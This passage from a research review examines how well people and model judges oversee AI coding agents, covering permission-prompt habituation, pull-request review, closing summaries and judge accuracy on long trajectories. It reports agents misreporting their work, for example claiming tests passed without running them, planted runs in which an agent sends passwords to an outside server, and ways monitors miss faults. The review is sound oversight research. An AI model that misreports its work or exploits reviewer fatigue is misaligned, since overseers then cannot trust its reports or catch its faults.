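The largest experiment tested a much simpler decision, whether to approve an action when Claude Code asks for permission. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) makes this decision instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment, which the company used to justify the change.

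A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed 6 that testers had refused. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have missed 11%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

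The decline is harder to interpret than the overall rate. The announcement does not say that the experimenters randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If they did not, testers who click "approve" without reading could be overrepresented among those who saw it after the fiftieth prompt, because they get through more prompts. Choosing a random minute of the session would not solve this, because fast clickers would still have seen more prompts by then. The experimenters would have needed to assign the prompt number at random and ensure that nearly everyone reached it. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the experimenters could not observe the same person becoming less careful.

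Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result favours a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so some may have seen little reason to refuse anything. The announcement does not say how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked in the experiment. Without those figures, we cannot tell whether people became worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve everything. People also approve most commands in ordinary use. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a design better suited to that question, in which each participant dealt with 18 actions by an assistant in one of two orders. The task required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 overreached.

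The overall result holds despite these doubts. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Seeing many prompts may have made this worse, but most of the failure was there from the start.

Inattention best explains this result. The evidence was in the prompt, and testers could see the danger without following a long argument or finding one bad step among hundreds. As far as the announcement describes it, the dangerous command came with no polished report or confident assurance to win the tester over, and the experimenters did not compare different ways of presenting it. Testers had seen more requests as a session went on, but they did not need to read more to judge this one, so the decline, if it is real, looks like habituation.

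### When the agent favours an option

One randomised experiment did vary what the agent argued for. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to analyse a dataset and recommend a policy. The specialists worked with Claude Code (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants did not know about the coin flip.

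On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference also made people more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance (p = .069). When later asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

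Neither option was wrong, so these choices were not false acceptances. The experiment shows how far an agent can move a decision between roughly equal options, and the agent's influence should be weaker when one option is clearly worse. The agent also gave reasons, which a careful analyst ought to consider, so the 86% includes the effect of its arguments as well as any effect of fluency or tone.

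*Computer Agent Arena*, a platform where people vote on the work of agents that operate computers, provides some evidence about visible effort. Across 2,201 votes on 12 agents, correctness influenced people's preferences most, but they also favoured agents that interacted with them and corrected their own mistakes, even when overall task completion was comparable. Self-correction suggests care, as does the migration agent's claim to have double-checked the refund logic. But it can also reflect real care, and agents that correct themselves may do better work in ways that task completion does not capture.

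## How people review agents' work in practice

A coding agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project that other developers can comment on, approve or reject. Reviews on the public site GitHub leave a record, and companies that make agents also record what users approve and when they interrupt the agent. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the people making those decisions had their own projects at stake. Researchers can count the approvals and comments, but they can't tell how many of the approved changes were wrong, because nobody planted known faults in the work.

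### Approval rates as reviewers gain experience

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests from the first seven months of 2025, written by 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten. Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time and divided them into ten equal groups.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
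|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones shows a smaller rise in approval, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This figure is probably more reliable, because the tenths pool everyone's reviews. If Yu and colleagues ranked those reviews by how many the person had already done, as their description suggests, the last tenth contains only the most active reviewers. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving.

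The researchers favour habituation as the explanation and ran several checks. The median size of the pull requests stayed flat, so approval rose with repetition rather than with a change in length. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. In separate regressions for each of 343 reviewers, approval tended to rise with the number of reviews but not with the date. People who had reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points), although few reviewers had enough data for this comparison.

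None of these checks rules out that the agents improved. All four main agents received updates during 2025. Better agents would get more of their pull requests approved without changing the approval rate for human-written ones, and if several agents improved at the same time, their approval rates would rise together. A reviewer's number of reviews also increases over time, so a regression on a typical reviewer's 17 reviews can hardly separate the effect of doing more reviews from the effect of the date. Developers may also have learned to use the agents better. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that, with experience, people write better prompts and give agents more suitable tasks.

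A reviewer whose standards never changed could produce the same figures. Suppose someone approves 40% of sound changes and 10% of faulty ones. If the share of sound changes rises from 67% to 89%, their overall approval rate rises from about 30% to about 37%.

Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had merely learned that the agents were good, they would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. Their main evidence that inspection declined is that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a rank correlation of −0.56). But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because someone who carefully reads a good change may have nothing to write. Approving a change also calls for fewer comments than asking for corrections, so some of this correlation would appear under any explanation.

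The median wait between a pull request opening and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading, but they had no data on reading time and acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. Habituation is plausible, especially since Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but improvement in the agents would explain the pull-request data about as well.

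In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the agent pull requests that developers merged (accepted into the project) in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards the roughly 14% typical of human-written ones. They contrast this trend with habituation, but both could be real, because Agarwal and colleagues counted whether anyone reviewed a change at all, while Yu and colleagues looked at what repeat reviewers decided, mostly in earlier months.

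The results also depend on what counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Whether independent review is more or less common for agents' work than for human work depends on whether that developer counts as independent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 69.9% of 9,616 agent pull requests had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. They note that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a comment.

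Studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests get more or less discussion than human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues found less, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* reports more comments. An analysis cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code. More discussion could mean that reviewers looked more closely or that the code was worse.

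### Permission prompts and interruptions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, according to Anthropic's announcement of auto mode. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic sees the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

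The approval rate alone cannot show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% of them were fine. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of whether users refuse the 3% they should.

Users reject plans 13 times as often as single commands, even though a plan usually takes longer to read, so having more to read does not by itself make people approve. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and affect everything that follows. But a user may reject a plan only because they would prefer a different approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to object to a command that lists files.

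Users can also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The 97% figure therefore covers only requests that still reached a person.

Anthropic also used a model to search sessions flagged by its safety systems for seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, which is closer to a count of missed faults. The model found such actions in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

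As people use Claude Code more, they approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. According to Claude's own classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

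Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. The change may be sensible. If people catch few dangerous commands at permission prompts, they lose little protection by giving up the prompts and can use their attention elsewhere.

Other explanations are less encouraging. Turns may last longer when the agent does not stop for approval, which leaves more time to interrupt each one. Users who have turned off approval prompts can't refuse a step in advance, so interrupting is their main way to stop the agent. And people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it. An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but the figures don't measure how many faults users missed while they weren't watching.

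Some researchers have modelled how repeated requests might wear a reviewer down. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assumes that a reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ requests is

$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\right)$$

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request and only 20% of dangerous actions from the 65th onwards. In a simulation with 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the system referred every action to the reviewer, but only 42% when it referred the riskiest 64%. Turan chose this curve without fitting it to data from people, so the simulation shows only what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. Fatigue in the model depends on the number of requests, and the length and polish of each request play no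 part.

### What a closing summary leaves out

Developers who let an agent run without approving each step often rely on the message it writes at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs of what the agents had done, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. They had a language model split each summary into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Their measure of omission is

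$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of logged actions that a claim refers to}}{\text{number of logged actions}}$$

Omission averaged 0.906, so a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

This mostly reflects how short the summaries were. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary four claims. Because each claim can match only one action, even a claim like "I updated all twelve handlers", four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. Many of the missing actions may also be file reads and searches that a reviewer doesn't need to know about. Summary completeness differed by only 1.6 percentage points between sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code and sessions where they didn't, so a sparse summary did little to predict whether the developer would keep the code as written.

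Knowing how often the claims were false would be more useful, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's attempt to measure this failed validation. They had a model judge whether the log supported the claims that simple matching rules could not place. On a sample of 99 claims, the model agreed with a human coder only 56% of the time (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The model found support for 67% of the claims and the human for 36%. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the resulting estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. The omission measure relies partly on matches made by the same model, but because the model found support too readily, they argue that the summaries probably covered even less than reported.

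In one session that the human coder checked, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. In another, it claimed to have created a pull request, but the log contained no such action. Someone who read only the summary could not tell these claims from true ones.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether summaries drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan, log and summary to sequences of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored each summary by how much of its sequence appeared in the same order in the plan, minus how much appeared in the same order in the log. A positive score means the summary resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. The median score was zero across 2,327 sessions, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (a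 rank correlation of 0.55). The step that extracted the plans had passed its own validation.

However, part of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated. When the log contains every planned step in order, the summary shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the score cannot be positive. The further the agent departs from the plan, the higher the score can go. The researchers could estimate how much of the correlation comes from this by scoring each plan and log against a summary from an unrelated session.

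### Shortcuts that reviewers report

Several of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the agent's plan as a faithful description of its work. If summaries do drift towards the plan, they could reinforce this common shortcut, because someone who approved the plan may take a similar summary as confirmation that the agent did what it proposed.

One person who relied on test results pointed out that they are easier to review than the code. Another imagined not reading the code at all if people could guarantee the quality of the tests. Several skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its list of changes for anything odd. Few watched the agent as it worked, though they mostly gave it small tasks.

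They also deferred to agents in areas they didn't know well. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". This developer had read all the code but lacked the expertise to judge it by more than its appearance. Another felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers. Others were stricter, including one who read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system.

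Some interviewees treated a long run as a warning sign because they had seen agents lose track of the task after half an hour or more. Length can therefore make people more suspicious as well as more tired. However, length may not be a reliable warning. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the relationship between run length and failure reversed after the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

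Estes and colleagues note that reviewers of a pull request usually see only the changed code and the agent's description of it, since the full record is often too long to use. They cite an analysis of 23,247 agent pull requests in which the most common mismatch was that the agent described work that wasn't in the code. Developers were much less likely to merge pull requests with serious mismatches. They may have noticed the false descriptions, or those pull requests may have had other problems.

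Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* about how they reviewed human-written and AI-written pull requests. The respondents claimed to be more careful than the interviews suggest. Only 15.0% said they would trust AI-written code with complicated logic if the tests passed. When asked what most often convinced them to approve a change, 23.8% chose tests of the risky behaviour for AI-written code, compared with 41.0% for human-written code. For AI-written code, 55.2% said they needed to reason through the critical cases themselves.

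Respondents also knew that appearances can mislead. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. But respondents were describing their own standards, and someone who intends to think through every critical case may still, when busy, approve a change just because it passes the tests.

### The size of the change

In the same survey, 57.7% of reviewers said the size of a change affected their initial trust in AI-written code, compared with 45.0% for human-written code. About a quarter of those who found AI-written changes harder to approve mentioned the changes' scope or volume. One wrote that the sheer volume made it easier to get overwhelmed.

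*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, for every agent examined. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers approve large changes to avoid reading them. But a lower merge rate does not mean that reviewers miss fewer faults. For example, they might merge 70 of 100 small changes, including 5 faulty ones, and 40 of 100 large changes, including 8 faulty ones. Larger changes may also be merged less often because they fail more automated tests or because their authors abandon them.

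None of these field studies measured how review accuracy varied with the size of a change or the length of a session. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used would allow a rough measurement, since they record the number of actions and whether the developer later modified the agent's code. Later edits are an imperfect sign of a missed fault, because developers also change code when their requirements change.

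The closest evidence so far comes from experiments on code review. In the experiments on human-written code, developers found a smaller share of the defects in large changes. In another experiment, summarised by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. The researchers varied the code's complexity and whether they labelled it as written by a human or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while the label made no statistically reliable difference. This supports the claim that overseers miss more faults in complex work, but the experiment did not vary how polished the code looked.

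## Tests of model judges on longer trajectories

Developers increasingly use a second model to check an agent's work. These model judges are easier to study than people because researchers can give them hundreds of transcripts with known faults and compare their accuracy on short and long ones. Researchers could not make this comparison with the GitHub records.

### How a model judge reads a trajectory

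A judge can score one trajectory at a time, or read two attempts at the same task and pick the better one. Reward models usually give each trajectory a single score, and the attempt with the higher score wins. General-purpose language models often compare pairs. A judge that has to pick one of two attempts cannot approve both, so a general tendency to approve does not affect its accuracy, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. But the judge has to read about twice as much text at once.

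A judge can miss evidence in a long transcript for several reasons. The software that prepares the transcript may cut the evidence out, as with the judge described earlier that saw only the first 600 characters of each tool result. Even if the whole transcript fits, the judge has to find the decisive step. Language models divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens they can see, so a single line in a tool result tends to get a smaller share as the transcript grows. Many faults also show up only when the judge connects two passages, such as a budget the user set early on and a purchase made much later. Some newer judges are agents that use tools to open parts of the transcript, so they don't need to read all of it, but they may never open the part that contains the evidence.

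### Accuracy by input length

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools. In some tasks the agent should refuse a harmful request, and in others it should notice that its tools can't help. The rest involve carrying out a plan or recovering from errors.

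About 70% of the trajectories are real attempts by models such as Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers planted faults in the others, for example by changing a budget or making the agent repeat a failed call. In some cases they changed only the agent's messages, not its tool calls or results, so the faulty version reads much like the original. A panel of model judges scored every trajectory from 1 to 5. The researchers paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones and kept only the pairs whose order a model confirmed in a separate comparison. Two people also compared 291 of the pairs and mostly agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the task). The published figures do not show how often the two people agreed with the benchmark's labels.

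The researchers chose pairs of trajectories with similar lengths and shares of tool output, and included faulty trajectories in the same style as the good ones. In six of the seven task groups, the average lengths of the better and worse trajectories differ by about 5% or less. The exception is the refusal group, where the worse trajectories are almost twice as long (2,233 tokens compared with 1,219). A judge therefore could not score well just by preferring longer or tidier work. But because the pairs hold these cues roughly constant, the benchmark also cannot measure how much weight judges give them. It mainly tests b, the weight of substance in the earlier model.

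None of the 21 judges did very well. Qwen-Plus had the highest average accuracy, at 70.0%, although it had also produced some of the trajectories. Gemini 3 Flash scored 69.1% and GPT-5 68.5%. The best reward model, Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 69.2%.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The decline was steepest for the language models that compared pairs of trajectories and more gradual for the reward models. Wang and colleagues suggest that reading two trajectories at once overloaded the pairwise judges.

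### What the longest inputs contain

The drop above 32,000 tokens is probably based on few pairs. Wang and colleagues do not report how many pairs fall in each length range, but no trajectory in the benchmark is longer than 29,622 tokens, so the lengths must combine both trajectories in a pair. Only three task groups have trajectories long enough for a pair to reach 32,000 tokens, and the average pair in those groups has about 9,000 to 13,000.

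If the longest range contained ten pairs, a judge that is normally right 65% of the time would get four or fewer right about one time in ten. Several judges failing together would be weaker evidence than it seems, because they all judged the same pairs. The plot also shows macro-accuracy, which elsewhere in the study means an average that gives each task group equal weight. If the plot uses the same definition, one or two pairs from a small group could change the result a lot.

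The type of task also changes with length. The shortest pairs come mostly from the groups on unhelpful tools, refusals and easy single-turn plans. Only the groups on hard single-turn plans, hard multi-turn plans and error recovery can reach 32,000 tokens. The researchers defined a hard plan partly by its number of turns, so length and difficulty rise together. Qwen-Plus was right on 85% of the easy single-turn plans and 69% of the hard multi-turn ones. GPT-5 fell from 84% on the easy plans to 46% on the 73 hard multi-turn pairs, which is no better than guessing. These declines could reflect harder plans, longer transcripts or both.

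Sorting the same benchmark by number of turns gives a different picture.

| Turns in the trajectory | Language-model judges | Reward models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% | 3.4 points |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% | 4.5 points |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% | 7.0 points |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% | 6.4 points |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% | 13.8 points |

The language models did better on the trajectories with the most turns than on those with the fewest, while the reward models fell almost to chance. As token count rose, however, the language models declined most. A few very long tool results may be harder for a pairwise judge than many short turns, which might explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this. Task type also varies with length, since the group on unhelpful tools makes up most of the shortest trajectories.

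The comparison also doesn't show whether judging trajectories in pairs is worse than judging them one at a time, because the reward models differ from the language models in size and training too. A fairer test would have the same model judge trajectories both ways.

Random errors pull accuracy towards chance (50%) but not below it. If judges really do score reliably below 50% on long inputs, then either something about the worse trajectory leads them to prefer it, or they use different standards from the benchmark's labels.

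### What judges wrongly rewarded

Wang and colleagues also read through the judges' mistakes and found several patterns. When no tool was useful, judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls over one that simply answered the question. The researchers call this "effort bias". An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to make needless calls.

Judges also gave agents credit for retrying a failed step, even when the agent repeated the identical call with no reason to expect a different result. The judge had to read the error message and compare the two calls to see that a retry was futile. People who voted on agents' work in Computer Agent Arena also favoured self-correction, but the self-correction they saw may have been useful.

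These two patterns fit the idea that judges respond to visible effort, but they don't seem to occur only in long transcripts. The bias towards needless tool calls appeared in a group whose trajectories were among the shortest, averaging about 1,360 tokens and two turns.

In a third pattern, which depends more directly on length, judges often failed to penalise an agent that broke a safety rule at the end of a long run of helpful turns. In one of the benchmark's conversations, an agent spends more than thirty messages helping with routine problems at a clinic. The user then asks for a script to switch off a badge check on the clinic's tablets, but hasn't filed the required change request. The agent should refuse, however helpful it has been until then.

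The benchmark grades safety by the worst moment in the trajectory, but a judge that forms an overall impression may come closer to averaging. Suppose it gives each good turn +2 and the violation −10. With four good turns, the average is −0.4 and the judge rejects the run. With 37 good turns, the average is about +1.7 and the judge accepts it. Each turn counts for less in the longer transcript, as in the earlier example of dilution, but the transcript also has many more turns that look good.

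In another pattern, weaker judges rewarded the agent for completing the original plan even after the user had changed the request partway through. Wang and colleagues give no rates for these mistakes, so we can't tell how common they are or whether they are more frequent in longer trajectories.

### Slower alerts on longer runs

A judge can also watch an agent as it works, but it then needs to raise the alarm soon enough for someone to intervene. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured this in *StepShield*, using coding runs that GPT-4o and Claude 3 generated on request. In the faulty runs, the agent does something unauthorised at a known step, such as sending passwords to an outside server. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read each step as it arrived. The researchers compared it with a set of 847 text-matching rules.

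The main measure is the share of detected faulty runs in which the first alert came at the faulty step or within the next three steps. For the judge, this share fell from 71% in the shortest runs to 47% in the longest.

However, chance success on this measure also falls with length. The alert has to land in a window of at most four steps, and the window does not grow with the run. If a run has n steps and the fault occurs at step s, a monitor that raises an alert at one random step succeeds with probability

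$$\frac{\min(4,\; n - s + 1)}{n}$$

The chance of success is 50% when the fault is at step 4 of 8 and 20% when it is at step 10 of 20. The researchers say they drew run lengths evenly from 3 to 20 steps and placed each fault evenly between the second step and the second-to-last. The last column of the table shows the average chance of success with those settings.

| Length of run | GPT-4.1 mini | Text-matching rules | Random step (calculated) |
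|---|---|---|---|
| 3–8 steps | 71% | 34% | 56% |
| 9–14 steps | 59% | 26% | 33% |
| 15–20 steps | 47% | 18% | 22% |

The judge's lead over the random monitor is 15 points in short runs, 26 in medium ones and 25 in long ones, so the decline does not show that it became worse at recognising faults. The exact chance level depends on whether the random monitor can fire before the fault, but on either assumption it falls by more than the judge's score. (The text-matching rules do worse than random because they often react to harmless code early in a run.)

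The measure leaves out faulty runs that the judge missed entirely, and Felicia and colleagues do not report these misses by run length. Their longest runs have 20 steps, compared with about two thousand in the database migration from the first section.

### Length or difficulty

To isolate the effect of length, a study has to add material without making the fault harder to recognise. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) did this in one experiment, in which judges had to decide whether a service had revealed one customer's data to another. They saw two runs of the same session, with only the other customer's data changed between them, and had a simple rule to block the assistant's answer if it was different in the second run. The answer always came halfway through the session, and the surrounding turns had nothing to do with whether there was a leak, so longer sessions added filler but left the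 comparison the same.

As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven models, Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) and Qwen 2.5 (72B), lost up to 39 points of accuracy. The other five (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 (70B) and DeepSeek's chat model) stayed about level or improved by up to 9 points. The average across models declined smoothly, but Xu points out that no individual model followed that curve. All seven models are old and the sessions were artificial, but this is good evidence that length alone can make some judges much less accurate, but not all.

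*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that length is often not the main problem. JEV is a commercial judge from the company TypeSafe that returns a verdict with probabilities but no explanation. The study compared it with sixteen other judges, including OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-6 Astra. The judges assessed single answers or pairs of answers, not agents' trajectories. The researchers divided each benchmark into thirds by length.

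| Benchmark | JEV, shortest third | JEV, longest third | GPT-6 Astra, shortest third | GPT-6 Astra, longest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (general preferences) | 93.4% | 91.4% | 94.4% | 90.4% |
| HaluEval (support from evidence) | 88.2% | 87.1% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| JudgeBench (difficult correctness) | 79.5% | 76.1% | 90.6% | 98.3% |
| RM-Bench (varied writing style) | 89.5% | 80.1% | 90.7% | 90.3% |

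Li and colleagues conclude that length does not cause JEV's disadvantage against GPT-6 Astra, because the gap between them barely changes with length on the first two benchmarks. However, both judges did slightly worse on the longest items on those benchmarks, which the gap alone does not show. GPT-6 Astra's four-point drop on RewardBench is probably more than noise, although it is one of many comparisons. On JudgeBench, the gap grew from 11 to 22 points, mostly because GPT-6 Astra did better on the longest items.

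JEV's large drop came on RM-Bench, where longer answers tend to have a more detailed style. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, JEV's accuracy was 8.8 points lower than when the two answers matched in style, while GPT-6 Astra's was only 1.7 points lower. The apparent effect of length on this benchmark is therefore at least partly an effect of style. Other researchers have tested the effect of style by planting stylistic cues and padding.

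The kind of judgment mattered more than length. JEV was about level with GPT-6 Astra on the quality of chat answers, which can be judged mostly from the text itself, but 28 points behind on logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the solution.

These results don't contradict the drop in accuracy on Plan-RewardBench. The longest input in the JEV study was about 3,600 tokens, and Wang and colleagues also found fairly stable accuracy below 4,000. Any disagreement would concern much longer inputs, which the JEV study did not include.

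*AGENTHORIZON*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests more recent models on long recordings. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues had people record computer tasks that usually involved two applications, such as a spreadsheet program and a web browser. The median recording has 121 steps and the longest has 358. The same people wrote the instructions in closely related pairs. The researchers then swapped the two recordings in a pair to get coherent, finished work that did not meet the request. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the design without any trouble.

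Lù and colleagues divided the main test set into a harder and an easier part according to how often three other models judged each recording correctly. Recordings in the two parts are almost equally long, with medians of 122 and 118 steps. Yet GPT-5.5 scored 81% on the harder part and 93% on the easier one, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76% and 95%. (These figures average accuracy on correct and faulty recordings, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.) Length can explain very little of these differences. But the researchers don't report accuracy by length, so the same judges might still do worse on recordings of 300 steps than on recordings of 50.

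### Reading only part of the record

A judge might do better if it sees less irrelevant material. Felicia and colleagues varied how many earlier steps GPT-4.1 mini could see. It gave a timely alert in 52% of the faulty runs it detected when it saw only the current step, 59% when it also saw the previous five, and 55% when it saw the whole history. The researchers suggest that irrelevant early steps made faults harder to spot. This is plausible, but a four-point difference on roughly 390 detected runs could be chance, and the whole history was never more than 20 steps. Showing a judge only a fixed number of recent steps would also be risky, because it might miss a much earlier instruction that makes a later action unauthorised.

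Lù and colleagues tested some judges as coding agents, which searched the log and opened screenshots as needed, and gave others all the screenshots and actions at once. They tested most of the models both ways, but Claude Opus 4.7 only as a coding agent. The table shows results on the harder part, with sensitivity (d′) and criterion (k) calculated from the published rates. A negative k means the judge leaned towards rejecting work.

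| Judge | How it read the recording | Faulty work rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 81% | 44% | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 90% | 28% | 1.86 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 85% | 30% | 1.55 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 90% | 34% | 1.67 | −0.43 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 62% | 6% | 1.83 | 0.62 |
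| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 65% | 25% | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 75% | 23% | 1.42 | 0.02 |

Tools made GPT-5.5 much better at telling correct work from faulty work and left its overall strictness unchanged. It opened only about 12 screenshots per recording on average. With tools, Qwen became worse at distinguishing the two, mainly because it rejected more correct work, and Gemini changed little. Selective reading can help on long records, but the benefit depends on the judge choosing the right parts.

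The judges that received everything at once saw shrunken screenshots, and some of them, including Qwen and Gemini, saw four steps combined into a single image. This weakens the comparison because GPT-5.5 may have gained partly from seeing the details more clearly. GPT-5.5's score also depended on the software around it, at 81% with OpenAI's own coding tool and 77% with another. The strictness figures may not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers selected these items for being hard to judge.

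In a further test, the judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, and its accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing. When Qwen 3.6 27B saw the whole recording but not the instruction, it accepted about 99% of the recordings, whether the work was correct or faulty. The faulty work looked as complete as the correct work, and a judge could recognise it only by checking the steps against the request.

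Judges had particular trouble with side effects, where the person did what the instruction asked but also did something harmful or unwanted. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which the person completed a project update and then posted it to a company-wide channel, which the instruction had not asked for. In the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 correctly identified only 24% of the side effects, Claude Opus 4.7 identified 12%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 7%.

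Those low figures overstate how often the judges approved such work, because a judge got credit only if it rejected the recording and named the right type of fault. GPT-5.5 accepted only about 30 of the 301 faulty recordings in the harder part. Even if all 30 contained side effects, it would have rejected about 72% of the 107 recordings with side effects there. It evidently often noticed something was wrong but named the wrong type of fault, which might still send a human reviewer to the wrong part of a long recording.

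## Tests of model judges for surface bias

Researchers use paired edits to find out what influenced a judge's verdicts, since its accuracy on short and long transcripts does not show this. They give the judge the same work twice with one thing changed and compare the verdicts. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines surface bias roughly as a systematic difference in verdicts when only the style changes. The size of that difference corresponds to c in the earlier model. If researchers instead keep the style and plant a fault, the difference corresponds to b, the weight of substance.

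Judges sometimes change their verdict when they see exactly the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each unedited prompt twice and measured

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a repeat})$$

If 26% of verdicts change after the edit and 10% change when the judgment is repeated without it, the difference is 16 percentage points. Differences in length can also distort a test of another cue, so *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits such tests to pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one.

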